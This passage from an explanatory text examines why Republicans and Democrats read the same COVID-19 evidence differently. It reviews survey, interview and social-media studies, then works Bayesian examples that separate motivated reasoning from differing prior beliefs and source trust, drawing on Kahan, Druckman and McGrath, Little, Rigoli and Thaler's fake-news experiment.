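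A phone's location does not show why its owner left home. A warehouse worker travels more than an accountant who can work from home, whatever either believes about the virus. The phone data also describe areas rather than individual voters. The survey answers measure beliefs more directly, but they do not show why people hold them.

The political gap in perceived risk from the virus was wider at the end of 2020 than in the spring. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of Americans taken on March 24 and in mid-December. The correlation between conservatism and perceived risk was −0.36 in March and −0.54 in December, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect negative one. Political ideology accounted statistically for about 13% of the variation in perceived risk in March and 29% in December.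 The two surveys are not strictly comparable because the researchers cut the number of risk questions from eight to four between them.

The partisan gap seems to have widened mostly after the spring. For *A darkening spring*, Priniski and Holyoak (2022) surveyed Americans on March 13, April 17 and May 19. Conservatives rated the virus as less severe than liberals did throughout, but ratings rose by roughly the same amount across the political spectrum once the first wave arrived. In *Political Partisanship and Anti-Science Attitudes in Online Discussions about Covid-19*, Rao, Morstatter and colleagues (2020) examined 27 million American tweets from January 21 to May 1. They classified users partly by whether they linked to health agencies and journals or to conspiracy sites, and by the politics of the news sites they shared. Political and scientific leanings were correlated, but contrary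 to the researchers' expectations, polarization did not grow over those months. Their data end just as the first states were reopening.

The gap therefore already existed on March 13, when few Americans had any direct experience of the disease. But they had heard from politicians, including Trump, who had compared the virus to the common flu four days earlier.

In surveys, Democrats tended to overestimate an infected person's risk of hospitalization, while Republicans tended to underestimate the danger. Brookings' *How misinformation is distorting COVID policies and behaviors*, which draws on monthly surveys of 35,000 adults, attributes differences in what people knew at least partly to the information that reached them. Some of the Democrats' error may have been innocent, because calculating the risk from confirmed cases alone exaggerates it. A Republican who had heard mainly about mild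 cases could have underestimated the danger just as innocently.

### The same news, two conclusions

The sociologist Stephanie Ternullo was already interviewing residents of three small Midwestern communities about politics when the pandemic began. The communities, identified by pseudonyms, were Iverson, Wisconsin, which votes Democratic; Meriville, Indiana, which votes Republican; and Williston, Minnesota, which can go either way. *I'm Not Sure What to Believe* (Ternullo 2022) is based on 293 interviews with 86 people between June 2019 and November 2020, so she could compare how people formed opinions about the virus with how they had followed the news a year earlier.

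In March 2020, interviewees in both parties worried about both health and jobs. Rose, a Democrat in Iverson, spoke first about neighbors who lived paycheck to paycheck, then about protecting her elderly mother. By April and May, most committed partisans saw a trade-off between health and the economy and took their party's side. Fred, a Republican retiree in Meriville, had praised a "good, scientific, steady approach" in March. In late April he still wanted the governor to consult experts, but he didn't think it was too soon for a partial reopening.

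Undetected infections were the clearest case of Republicans and Democrats reading the same fact differently. Interviewees in both parties accepted that the official count was too low, especially as news emerged of infected people without symptoms. In *What stops Americans from trusting science on covid?*, an article based on 117 of the interviews from March to May, Ternullo reported that the undercount alarmed Democrats, who pictured the virus moving unseen through their towns, but tended to reassure Republicans. Cal, a Republican in Meriville, was less worried in late April than before because the virus now seemed so widespread and "most healthy people recover."

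Both reactions have some logic, because Democrats and Republicans each focused on a different part of the news. Suppose a county turns out to have had ten times as many infections as its official count, with no change in the number of deaths. An infected person's risk of dying is then a tenth of what it had seemed, but a resident's chance of having been infected is ten times as high. These changes cancel out, so a resident's overall risk of dying of COVID-19 in that period is the same as before.

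Each group focused on the half of the evidence that suited its party's position on reopening, as motivated reasoning would predict. But the same pattern would appear if one group's news outlets had emphasized silent spread and the other's had emphasized low fatality rates. Interviews about which outlets people trusted cannot establish which reports they had seen.

People disputed the death count in the same way. By the autumn, some pointed out that most of the dead had other illnesses, and concluded that COVID-19 had not killed them. Others replied that without it these people would still have been alive. Jeff, a Republican in Williston, thought the evidence was "clear" that the virus was less dangerous than everyone had been led to believe. Many Republicans took the fall in cases after the spring lockdowns as proof that the early models had been wrong. This repeated the mistake of judging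 the Imperial College projection by the eventual death toll. Some interviewees suspected manipulation, but Ternullo found that partisans more often agreed on the figures, or at least agreed that any errors were honest, and disagreed about what the figures meant.

Hostility to experts was uncommon in these towns. The great majority of interviewees wanted politicians to follow expert advice, and even those who cited poor science to oppose restrictions accused politicians of being unscientific. Growing suspicion of a scientific agency was more typical of Democrats, a substantial minority of whom had lost trust in the CDC by the autumn because they believed Trump had filled its upper ranks with "yes men."

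Many people never settled on a reading of the evidence. Ternullo divided her interviewees into three groups. "Trusted sourcers" relied on one or two outlets, usually partisan ones, even if they claimed to distrust all media, and they polarized quickly. "Triangulators" compared sources and tried to discount the bias in each, which led some to a firm opinion and left others unsure. "Nonbelievers" trusted no outlet and knew too little about politics to tell which side a report favored. Ben, a young independent in Williston, wished he could inspect hospital records himself. In May he told Ternullo he felt "unable to comment on the coronavirus hardly."

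An opinion poll might record someone like Ben as a moderate, although he had no opinion. He also fits poorly with any theory that party loyalty decides how people read evidence. Danielle, an Iverson resident who had always voted for Democratic presidential candidates, was equally unsure what to believe, because she trusted neither CNN nor Fox News to tell her what the government was doing.

Ternullo thinks politically motivated reasoning describes the trusted sourcers well. Her interviews support this insofar as the same people moved toward their party's position as it became clear. But the interviews cannot show how Fred or Rose would have interpreted the opposite evidence. All 86 interviewees were white, and those who dropped out were mostly the least political, so she may have understated how common uncertainty was. She does not claim that the proportions hold for the country as a whole.

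### Official data and careful charts

Many opponents of restrictions studied the evidence closely. In *Viral Visualizations*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected almost 500,000 tweets about pandemic charts and maps, posted between January and July 2020. They also spent about six months observing five Facebook groups, each with 10,000 to 300,000 followers. They call the skeptics "anti-mask," as shorthand for a range of views, including that officials had exaggerated the pandemic and that schools should reopen.

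The researchers used software to sort Twitter users into networks based on who replied to, mentioned or retweeted whom. The skeptics formed the fourth-largest network, with more than 2,500 users. They shared 1,799 charts, which were much like everyone else's, with line charts, bar charts and maps that could have appeared in a health department's report. The sorting was rough, and it placed Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, in the skeptics' network because they attacked him so often.

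Members of the Facebook groups taught one another to download figures from state health departments, shared files when a county published nothing, and argued over whether to plot deaths or deaths per head. One group banned posts that were not members' own work, to keep discussion based only on the data. An epidemiologist might have made some of the same complaints they did. They objected that case counts rise when more people are tested, and some argued that only random sampling could reveal the true infection rate. In Texas, local officials in contact with one of the groups found that a backlog of unaudited tests was distorting the state's figures, and the state investigated.

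Other habits look more like reasoning toward a fixed conclusion. In the groups that favored original work, members rarely shared charts from mainstream sources. When they did, it was usually because a chart agreed with them or because they wanted to argue that journalists and officials manipulated data. Many members dismissed case counts as too easy to inflate and said deaths were the only reliable measure, but members also argued that doctors were attributing too many deaths to COVID-19. The CDC then published excess deaths, the number of deaths above what is normal for the time of year. That number doesn't depend on what doctors write on death certificates, but one member blamed the excess on lockdowns. Each of these objections has some merit, but together they left almost no measure that could have shown the pandemic to be serious.

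That is suggestive, but different members may have raised the different objections, and someone who sincerely distrusted case counts may not have doubted death certificates. Lee and colleagues also chose groups that had formed around opposition to restrictions, so they were bound to find agreement within them. They did not observe comparable groups of people who wanted restrictions to continue, so they could not tell whether those people were any quicker to check a chart that alarmed them.

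Lee and colleagues conclude that better charts and more training in how to read data would not have changed the skeptics' minds. They have good evidence that these skeptics could handle data. But people who join a group to make charts are unlikely to be typical opponents of lockdown, some of whom may have lacked that training. People who are skilled with charts can also draw wrong conclusions from them. Members used well-made charts to argue that the virus was no worse than the flu, in a summer when recorded deaths were already several times those of a typical flu season.

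### Whom people distrusted

The skeptics on Facebook often objected more to the people who produced a figure than to the figure itself. Two survey teams tried to measure how much that kind of distrust mattered.

Priniski and Holyoak recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After excluding those who failed attention checks, they had 628 people in March and 1,610 in April and May. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as that COVID-19 is no more severe than the flu. In March, distrust of Democratic politicians was by far the strongest predictor of thinking the virus was mild, with a coefficient of −0.61. Fear of a future COVID-19 vaccine came second at −0.17, and distrust of large medical organizations was weaker still at −0.11.

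By April and May, the figure for distrust of Democrats had fallen to −0.41. The next largest were −0.26 for wanting to reopen the economy, which the researchers had not asked about in March, −0.23 for fear of a vaccine, and −0.20 for distrust of medical organizations. In both periods, once the researchers accounted for these attitudes, whether a person was liberal or conservative did not help predict how serious they thought the virus was. Priniski and Holyoak conclude that pre-pandemic distrust of Democratic politicians and medical science drove early skepticism.

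The data do not establish that distrust of Democrats caused skepticism about COVID-19. The researchers measured distrust partly by asking whether people agreed that some politicians "are making a big deal out of COVID-19 for political gain." Anyone who thought the virus was mild, for whatever reason, would be inclined to agree. Agreement may therefore be a result of skepticism as well as a cause, and some of the strong correlation between distrust and skepticism comes from asking nearly the same question twice. The researchers also measured distrust at the same time as skepticism, not before the pandemic.

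Party could still have mattered despite this result. If being a Republican leads someone to distrust Democratic politicians, and that distrust leads them to doubt the virus, then an analysis that holds distrust constant will make party seem irrelevant even though it caused the distrust.

In March, people who wanted to halt immigration or avoid contact with Chinese people to stop the virus spreading were somewhat more likely to take it seriously. These people were mostly conservative, and a dangerous virus supported a policy they may already have favored. This counts against the simple explanation that conservatives wanted the virus to be harmless. In the later surveys, people with these views were no longer more likely to take the virus seriously.

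In *Follow the scientists?*, Safford, Whitmore and Hamilton asked a panel of New Hampshire residents whether "scientists adjust their findings to get the answers they want." The question did not mention the virus or any politician. The panel was recruited through randomly selected phone numbers, with 650 respondents in March 2020 and 959 in July. About 31% agreed, 53% disagreed and the rest were unsure.

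In July, 95% of those who strongly disagreed that scientists adjust their findings wanted the government to put containing the virus ahead of restarting the economy, compared with 14% of those who strongly agreed. Republicans were much more likely to agree, so the researchers controlled for party, age, gender and education. Belief that scientists adjust their findings still predicted less worry about infection, less mask-wearing, less concern that the worst was yet to come and less support for putting containment first. Party mattered too, with the odds of expecting worse to come 94% lower for Republicans than for Democrats.

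The panel also rated two Republican leaders. Trump openly dismissed scientific advice, while New Hampshire's governor, Chris Sununu, sought it and issued a stay-at-home order. Approval of Trump's handling of the pandemic ranged from 8% among people who strongly disagreed that scientists adjust their findings to 77% among those who strongly agreed. Sununu's approval varied much less across these groups, and the differences disappeared once the researchers controlled for party and background. His overall approval was 73%, compared with 37% for Trump, which suggests that people did not judge leaders only by party.

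Safford and colleagues cannot say which belief came first. A bar owner who resented the shutdown might have decided afterward that the scientists behind it were dishonest. But in 2016 the researchers found that answers to the same question predicted trust in the CDC over the Zika virus, so this kind of suspicion did not begin with COVID-19.

A person who sincerely believes that scientists adjust their findings has a reason to give any new study little weight, even without wanting a particular result. That person should also have been wary of the Santa Clara survey, whose results suited opponents of lockdown, but the panel was not asked about it. In addition, one of the four measures concerned priorities rather than facts.

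### News diet and reasoning skill

Comparing countries is one way to test whether conservatism itself made people doubt the virus. In March, Pennycook and colleagues asked the same questions of 689 people in the United States, 642 in the United Kingdom and 644 in Canada. They surveyed the first two countries again in December. The table gives the correlation between conservatism and two kinds of belief. Fact-checkers and news reports had identified the false claims used in the survey.

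| Correlation with conservatism | United States | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk, March | −0.36 | −0.26 | −0.02 |
| Perceived risk, December | −0.54 | not surveyed | −0.18 |
| Belief in false claims, March | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Belief in false claims, December | 0.51 | not surveyed | 0.21 |

British conservatives in March saw as much risk from the virus as anyone else, so it is unlikely that conservative psychology leads people to play down a virus everywhere. Leaders' statements are a more plausible cause. Boris Johnson, the Conservative prime minister, mostly deferred to experts, whereas Trump often contradicted his. But Canada complicates this explanation. An early study of Canadian politicians' tweets had found no party playing the pandemic down, yet Canadian conservatives were also less worried than liberals. Pennycook and colleagues note that American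 political disputes tend to spill over into Canada. Their samples came from an online survey firm and did not exactly represent any of the three countries.

Even if leaders' messages did cause the American gap, people may simply have believed their usual sources rather than protected their political identity. The researchers therefore asked Americans how much they trusted particular news outlets. In March, trust in conservative outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart predicted belief in false claims, and conservatism did not reliably predict it once the researchers accounted for media trust. In December, conservatism still predicted false beliefs, but about half as strongly as trust in conservative outlets did. These results fit an explanation based on where people got their news. But people choose their news partly for political reasons, so media trust is no easier to separate from politics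 here than distrust of Democrats was from party in the California psychologists' surveys.

The motivated numeracy hypothesis holds that people who are good with numbers use that skill to defend their group's position, and so polarize more. Pennycook and colleagues tested this by combining measures of numeracy, scientific knowledge, resistance to tempting wrong answers and resistance to impressive-sounding nonsense. Contrary to the hypothesis, people who scored well in March believed fewer false claims in all three countries, and this was as true of conservatives as of liberals.

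The December results fit motivated reasoning better. The correlation between test scores and belief in false claims was −0.43 among strong Democrats but only −0.21 among strong Republicans. Strong Republicans with higher scores still tended to believe fewer false claims, but skill seemed to help them less. The researchers' figures also imply that the party gap in perceived risk was about twice as wide among people who scored well above average as among those who scored well below it.

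Pennycook and colleagues doubt that this reveals a motive. When they controlled for trust in different media, the pattern for false claims was no longer statistically significant, although the pattern for perceived risk remained. They suggest that people who think more analytically may hold firmer prior beliefs about political subjects, and that weighing new evidence against those beliefs is not irrational in itself.

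In the New Hampshire survey, Safford and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Republicans and Democrats with more education differed less on whether they expected worse to come, wore masks and put containment first. On climate change, surveys usually find that education widens the gap between the parties. The July findings from New Hampshire and the December result may both be right, because years of schooling and reasoning test scores measure different things, and July was earlier in the dispute. But anyone who reads the December result as able people defending their party also has to explain why the most educated partisans in New Hampshire disagreed least.

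## How can motivated reasoning be told apart from different prior beliefs?

Two people can disagree after reading the same study because they disagreed beforehand, or because they gave the study different weight. By Bayes' rule, their final odds are their prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so researchers cannot recover either number from a survey that records only final beliefs. Even if researchers know that two people weighed a study differently, they still have to find out why. The difference counts as motivated reasoning only if it came from a wish to reach one conclusion, but it could also have come from an earlier belief about the subject or a different opinion of the people who ran the study. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists this problem among three basic questions that the field has yet to answer.

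Measuring people's beliefs, showing them a study and seeing whether the parties move apart doesn't distinguish motivated reasoning from different prior beliefs. Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, explains why in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (2016), using six imaginary people who read a study suggesting that humans are the main cause of global warming. All six think the study's result is three times as probable if humans are the main cause as if they are not. But two of them, Ron and Rose, had come across the study before the experiment and already taken it into account. They are right to give it a likelihood ratio of 1 the second time, which leaves their beliefs unchanged.

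| | Party | Belief before | Likelihood ratio used in the experiment | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donny | Democrat | 67% | 3 | 86% |
| Dave | Democrat | 91% | 3 | 97% |
| Daphne | Democrat | 33% | 3 | 60% |
| Rita | Republican | 1% | 3 | 3% |
| Ron | Republican | 9% | 1 | 9% |
| Rose | Republican | 67% | 1 | 67% |

The average gap between the parties grows from 38 points to about 55. The number of Democrats who think humans are probably responsible rises from two to three, while the number of Republicans who think so stays at one. Yet nobody has distorted the evidence to suit a party. Rita even tripled her odds that humans are responsible, though an agree-or-disagree poll would have recorded no change in her answer.

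Prior exposure of this kind would be a serious problem for any experiment on the reopening debate. By the summer of 2020, most Americans had heard months of argument about masks, schools and death rates. A participant who was unmoved by one more study might have been protecting a political position, or might have already heard the same arguments.

### Group identity and the likelihood ratio

Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning by how a person determines the likelihood ratio of new evidence. Instead of judging the quality of the evidence, as someone seeking the truth would, she unconsciously bases the ratio on how accepting the evidence would affect her standing among people who share her values. If her group holds that a risk is exaggerated, she sees studies that confirm the risk as weak and studies that dismiss it as strong.

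He considers this perfectly rational for the individual in many cases. One voter's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends if she disagrees with them about it. That argument is weaker for a contagious disease. A woman who wrongly decided in 2020 that the virus was harmless could have caught it as a result, so she had a personal reason to get the answer right.

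In a 2011 experiment, Kahan and two colleagues showed members of the public the credentials of eminent scientists and asked whether each was an expert on global warming, nuclear waste or gun control. One profile described a meteorology professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had a Harvard doctorate and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Half the participants read that he considered the risk high, and the other half read that he considered it low. Participants were much more likely to call him an expert if he took the position most common among people who shared their cultural outlook.

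A skeptic could attribute this to confirmation bias. Perhaps people already had an opinion about global warming and doubted anyone who contradicted it, without considering their group. In that case, the prior determines the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule allows this because it specifies only how to combine the prior and the likelihood ratio, not how to arrive at them. But someone who judges evidence entirely by her existing belief will never correct a mistake. If she also considers the evidence on its merits, she will get to the truth more slowly than she should, as Kahan observes in an online essay.

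He replies that a person's prior and likelihood ratio can match without either producing the other, because group identity can cause both. It gave her the opinion years ago and now shapes which new evidence she believes. To an observer, she looks exactly like someone with confirmation bias.

The two explanations make different predictions if an experimenter can change what evidence means for people's group without changing their prior beliefs. Kahan and his colleagues tried this with geoengineering, the use of technology to counteract warming, which might make limits on emissions less necessary. People who favored free markets rated evidence of global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, while people suspicious of markets rated it as weaker than they did after reading about tighter emission limits. Learning of a possible remedy should not change anyone's prior belief about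 whether the planet is warming, so confirmation bias does not predict either shift.

Another test is to ask people about an unfamiliar topic. Few people had an opinion on nanotechnology, but when researchers told them about its risks, they divided along cultural lines. Kahan argues that their outlook must have divided them, because they had no prior to confirm. Neither experiment rules out every explanation based on prior beliefs, though. A free-market conservative may suspect that climate scientists want to regulate business, and may trust them more after learning that some are working on a technical fix. And people who have never heard of nanotechnology still have general beliefs about how often new technologies turn out to be dangerous.

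### Switching the result or the party label

Most experiments on the subject use one of two designs. An outcome-switching design describes the same study to everyone but reverses its result for half of them. A party-cue design gives everyone the same information but changes which party is said to endorse it. Although participants in both designs see material of equal quality, any difference in how they judge it may not be due to politics.

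In the classic outcome-switching experiment, published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty short summaries of research on whether it deters crime. They kept the methods the same and varied the findings. Participants thought the research was stronger when it agreed with them, and said they were more confident in their views than before. Kahan thinks this comes very close to a proper test but sees two weaknesses. The researchers relied on participants' own reports that their views had hardened. They had also asked for those views just beforehand, and participants may not have wanted to admit that a page of text could sway them.

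He prefers to show each person only one version and compare groups. In one such experiment, participants watched a film of a protest. Some believed the protesters opposed abortion, and others believed they were campaigning for gay rights. People with the same values disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked and screamed at pedestrians, depending on which cause they thought the protest was for.

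Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that both standard designs change more than the motive. An experiment can show that a motive caused a difference only if the treatment affects people's reasoning solely through that motive. Reversing a study's result also changes how plausible the study is to someone with a given prior belief, and changing the endorser does the same if people have beliefs about which party tends to be right.

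The plausibility of a study's result can reasonably affect how sound a reader thinks the study is. Suppose a teacher is 90% sure that schools can reopen safely. Before looking at a new study's result, she thinks the study is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one gets it 50% of the time. If the study finds that reopening is safe, she should now think it 62% likely to be sound. If it finds that reopening is dangerous, she should think it only 26% likely to be sound. For a colleague with the opposite prior, these two percentages should be swapped. The two of them would reproduce the main result of the 1979 experiment even if neither wanted a particular answer to be true.

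The teacher should still not ignore a study she dislikes. Given even odds that the study is sound, its result has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3 whatever she believed beforehand, and a finding of danger should lower her confidence from 90% to 79%. If she first lowers her estimate that the study is sound because of its result, then uses that lower estimate to decide how much the result counts, she uses her prior twice and her confidence falls only to 85%. This error is confirmation bias, which can occur without a political motive.

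When participants rate a study as weak, the rating alone does not show that they gave it too little weight. Measuring how much their beliefs change would be better in principle. But on familiar subjects, many people are already so sure of their views that their beliefs would hardly change whether or not they weighed the study fairly, so Kahan does not insist on this measure.

Party cues have a similar problem. If a Republican sincerely believes that Republican politicians usually back sensible policies, their endorsement gives him a reason to think a policy he has never heard of is sensible. He may be wrong about his party, but following its lead is then no more motivated than following a doctor's advice. The same objection applies to the protest film, since someone who expects one kind of protester to be aggressive may see aggression in unclear footage without wanting to.

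### Two readers and one research team

In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Northwestern University political scientists Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue that almost all the supposed evidence of motivated reasoning about climate change would look the same if people wanted to be accurate but disagreed about which sources were credible. They call this the observational equivalence problem.

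An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Maria and Paul both think there is a 50% chance that the virus is less deadly than feared. A research team then reports that it is less deadly. A reliable team would report this 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. A biased team would report it either way. Maria thinks the team is 90% likely to be reliable, and Paul thinks it is 20% likely.

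For Maria, the probability of the report is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1, or 91%, if the claim is true, and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1, or 19%, if it is false. Her likelihood ratio is 91/19, or nearly 5, so she moves from 50% to about 83%. For Paul, the two probabilities are 98% and 82%, so his likelihood ratio is about 1.2 and he moves from 50% to about 54%. They now differ by nearly 30 points, although they initially agreed about the virus, read the same report and updated correctly.

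The example poses a bigger problem for outcome-switching designs if the team reports the opposite, that the virus is as deadly as feared. A biased team would never report that, so Maria and Paul both know the team is reliable, and both lower their probability that the virus is less deadly than feared to 10%.

| | Thinks the team reliable | Belief that the virus is less deadly, after the report that it is | Same belief, after the opposite report |
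|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 90% | 83% | 10% |
| Paul | 20% | 54% | 10% |

Paul moves 4 points for one result and 40 for the other. An experimenter who varied the result would probably classify him as a clear case of motivated reasoning, but he is only allowing for a bias he expects to run in one direction. He also has reason to trust the team less after the first report, because a biased team would have produced the same result. The probability he gives to the team being reliable falls from 20% to 11%, and even Maria's falls from 90% to 82%.

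Real experiments raise the same difficulty. Druckman and McGrath discuss one in which participants read that scientists agree humans are changing the climate. The message persuaded Democrats and those Republicans who knew little about politics or science, but not Republicans who knew a lot. The knowledgeable Republicans may have rejected it because it threatened their beliefs, or because they had heard enough about climate scientists to form a low opinion of them.

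Even when people's beliefs move away from the evidence, motivated reasoning may not be the cause. In another experiment, Republicans read one of eight messages urging the government to act on climate change. None of the messages increased their support, and three reduced it. The Republicans could have argued themselves into a stronger version of what they already thought. They could also have believed that the speaker was well informed and wanted the opposite of what they wanted, in which case it would be sensible to do the reverse of what the speaker advised.

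People who want to be accurate can still be wrong. Druckman and McGrath cite an experiment in which a video alleging a climate conspiracy made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that scientists agree about climate change. Other studies have found that people believe more strongly in climate change on warm days. In both cases people took in the information without regard to party. The video moved them away from the scientific view and warm days moved them toward it, though scientists would not consider a spell of warm weather credible evidence.

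Druckman and McGrath conclude that there is little clear evidence on whether motivated reasoning is common or rare. The difference between motivated reasoning and distrust of the researchers matters for anyone trying to persuade. If Paul rejects the finding because he distrusts the team, hearing it from a team he trusts could change his mind, but if he rejects it because of what it would mean for his side, he would reject it from the second team too.

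### Models with a motive in them

The example took Paul's 20% for granted and did not explain where his opinion of the team came from. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019), by Andrew Little, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a formal account of how wanting to believe one thing can affect beliefs about another. Little distinguishes core beliefs, where a person wants to reach a certain conclusion, from auxiliary beliefs, where she does not. His example is a reader who likes a politician and sees a newspaper report that she has abused her office. He may not care about the newspaper, but if he decides that it is biased, he can go on admiring her and keep his beliefs consistent.

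In the model, a person settles on whichever conclusion has the highest total of two terms:

log(probability of the conclusion given the evidence) + directional value of the conclusion

The first term represents the accuracy motive and the second represents the wish. A person with no wishes picks the most probable conclusion, while a person with a strong wish picks a less probable one that she likes better. This is close to Kunda's idea that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it.

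Applied to Maria, the model has her choose among four combined conclusions after the team reports that the virus is less deadly than feared:

| | Team is reliable | Team is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Virus is less deadly than feared | 74% | 9.1% |
| Virus is as deadly as feared | 8.2% | 9.1% |

If she cares only about accuracy, she picks the conclusion with a 74% probability. If she has spent the spring campaigning to keep schools shut and badly wants the virus to be as deadly as feared, her best conclusion is in the bottom row, where "biased" is slightly more probable than "reliable." She therefore decides that the team is biased, although she began 90% sure that it was not and has nothing against it. The conclusion she rejects is about eight times as probable as the one she chooses, so the directional value must exceed the logarithm of that ratio, about 2.1, or she will still pick the more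 probable conclusion.

Distrust of a source makes motivated reasoning even harder to tell apart from different prior beliefs. Distrust can explain a disagreement without any motive, as it did for Paul, but a motive can also produce the distrust. Controlling for trust can therefore hide the effect of party.

In Little's model, when a person's uncertainty follows a bell curve, the distortion equals the strength of the wish (the extra value of a slightly more pleasant conclusion) multiplied by the variance that remains after the person sees the evidence. The same wish therefore distorts beliefs more when the evidence is poor, as it was in April 2020. If wishes had stayed constant, better data should have brought partisans closer together, but in the surveys by Pennycook and his colleagues, the gap in perceived risk was wider in December than in March. Either the wishes grew stronger or something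 other than motivated reasoning, such as different news sources, widened the gap.

Partisans give more similar answers to factual questions when researchers pay them for correct ones. This fits the model, because payment should strengthen the accuracy motive. But Little notes that the answers become barely more accurate, and that the model could describe what people say they believe as well as what they actually believe. Some participants may stop giving answers that favor their side when it costs them money, without changing their beliefs.

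In *Masters of suspicion*, Francesco Rigoli (2021), a psychologist at City St George's, University of London, proposes that motives act after people have assessed the evidence. In this model, people assess the evidence unconsciously by Bayes' rule and then accept the hypothesis they expect to lead to the best consequences. An unemployed man is more likely to accept that unemployment benefits encourage people to look for work, because he gains if others act on that belief. He is unaware of having made a choice and experiences the accepted hypothesis as true. Evidence still matters, since accepting a badly supported hypothesis seldom leads to good consequences.

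Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, compares motivated reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is a good bet even if God's existence is unlikely. In Rigoli's example, a person unconsciously judges climate change to be only 20% likely to be real. Accepting it is worth 10 if it is real and 2 if it is not, so the expected value of accepting it is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8, or 3.6. If dismissing it as a hoax has an expected value of 2, the person will sincerely believe in climate change. The person's confidence is the difference between the two values, 1.6, so it depends on the stakes as well as the 20%. An oil executive could assess the same evidence in the same way and believe the opposite, because accepting climate change would lose the executive a lot of business if it turned out to be false.

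A survey could not distinguish Rigoli's believer from someone who has no stake and thinks climate change probable. But the model implies that a belief can change when the stakes change, even without new evidence. A restaurant owner who sold the business in May 2020 should have found the virus more frightening in June than one who still had rent to pay, if both had followed the same news. That would be hard to test outside a laboratory, because selling a restaurant also changes whom a person talks to and what they read. Rigoli uses the model to clarify what motivated reasoning would be, and leaves the question of how much of it occurs to experiments.

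### Thaler's true and fake messages

To rule out different priors as an explanation, the economist Michael Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, gave people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source, and looked for any response.

Thaler's experiment began with factual questions that had numerical answers. For one question, Thaler told participants that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency. Participants gave their median guess, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

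A computer then picked one of two sources at random. Messages from True News were always true, and messages from Fake News were always false. Participants saw a message from the chosen source saying that the answer was either greater or less than their guess. They did not know which source had sent it and had to estimate the probability that it was True News.

Suppose a woman guesses 50, believing the answer is equally likely to be above or below that number, and then reads that it is greater. True News would send this message if the answer is above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer is below 50. She considers these equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should not change her mind about the source. The same holds if she reads that the answer is less, and it holds whatever she believes about crime, because the message compares the answer with her own median guess.

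Thaler writes the general case as a sum:

log odds of True News = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × motive

The motive term is positive for a welcome message and negative for an unwelcome one. The number φ measures how susceptible a person is to motivated reasoning, and it is zero for a Bayesian. The likelihood ratio is 1, so its logarithm is zero, and only the motive can make a welcome message seem more truthful than an unwelcome one. People who give their priors too much weight, or who generally underreact to evidence, would still rate both messages the same.

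Thaler ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk in June 2018. Of the 1,300 people who finished, 987 passed the attention checks. Of those, 627 preferred the Democrats, 270 preferred the Republicans, and 90 rated the parties equally and were left out of the main analysis. Nine questions were about political subjects such as climate change, gun laws, refugees and crime. Accurate answers improved a participant's chance of winning $10.

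On average, participants thought messages that favored their party were 9 percentage points (standard error 0.6) more likely to be true than messages that favored the other party. The difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine political questions and larger among stronger partisans. Messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, fell in between, so people were too trusting of welcome messages as well as too suspicious of unwelcome ones.

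They also trusted Fake News more than True News, by 6 points. Someone who wants crime to have risen tends to guess too high. True News then tells him that the answer is lower, which he doesn't want to hear, and Fake News tells him that it is even higher. This pattern did not appear on neutral questions.

Half of the participants could revise their guesses. They were more likely to follow a message if it favored their party, and more likely to move away from the average guess than toward it. The messages therefore pushed people further apart, even though they carried no information about their source. Once Thaler accounted for how truthful people thought each message was, they were no longer detectably more likely to follow messages that favored their party.

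He checked several other explanations. People might not have understood what a median is, but the results were similar among those whose guess fell exactly in the middle of the range they had given. They might have thought Fake News sent random messages, but this would not change the prediction. If they were making a political statement rather than reporting a belief, they would already have made it in their first guess and had no reason to shift further in their party's favor afterward.

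It is harder to exclude the possibility that people answered hastily at first and that their considered opinion was closer to their party's. A welcome message would then seem more likely to be true once they had thought again. Thaler found that people spent about as long on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds). That makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because the same amount of thought could still move people toward their party. The main results held when he repeated the experiment a year later with new participants.

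The sample is a weaker part of Thaler's study. Kahan considers Mechanical Turk unsuitable for research on this subject because its users lean left and its conservatives may differ from other conservatives. Thaler reports that 76% of the Republicans in his sample approved of President Trump, compared with 87% in a Gallup poll around the same time. If stronger partisans are more biased, he may have underestimated Republicans' bias.

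The experiment is strong evidence that politically motivated reasoning exists, and it suggests that the effect is moderate. The 9-point gap is roughly the shift that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would produce in someone who started at even odds. The difference in trust between Maria and Paul moved them much further apart, by 29 points, without any motive. The effect of motive could be larger outside the laboratory, because participants judged only a bare message, while a real study has many more features that people can object to if they dislike its result. It could also be smaller, because good evidence constrains what people can believe.

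A related paper, *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), uses the method in reverse to find out which questions evoke a motive. As its title indicates, good news alone is not enough to evoke one. Almost everybody would have been glad to learn that the virus was mild, so if motivated reasoning divided the parties in 2020, the reason was probably what a mild virus would have meant for each side, rather than the hope of staying alive.

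### Changing the order of the evidence

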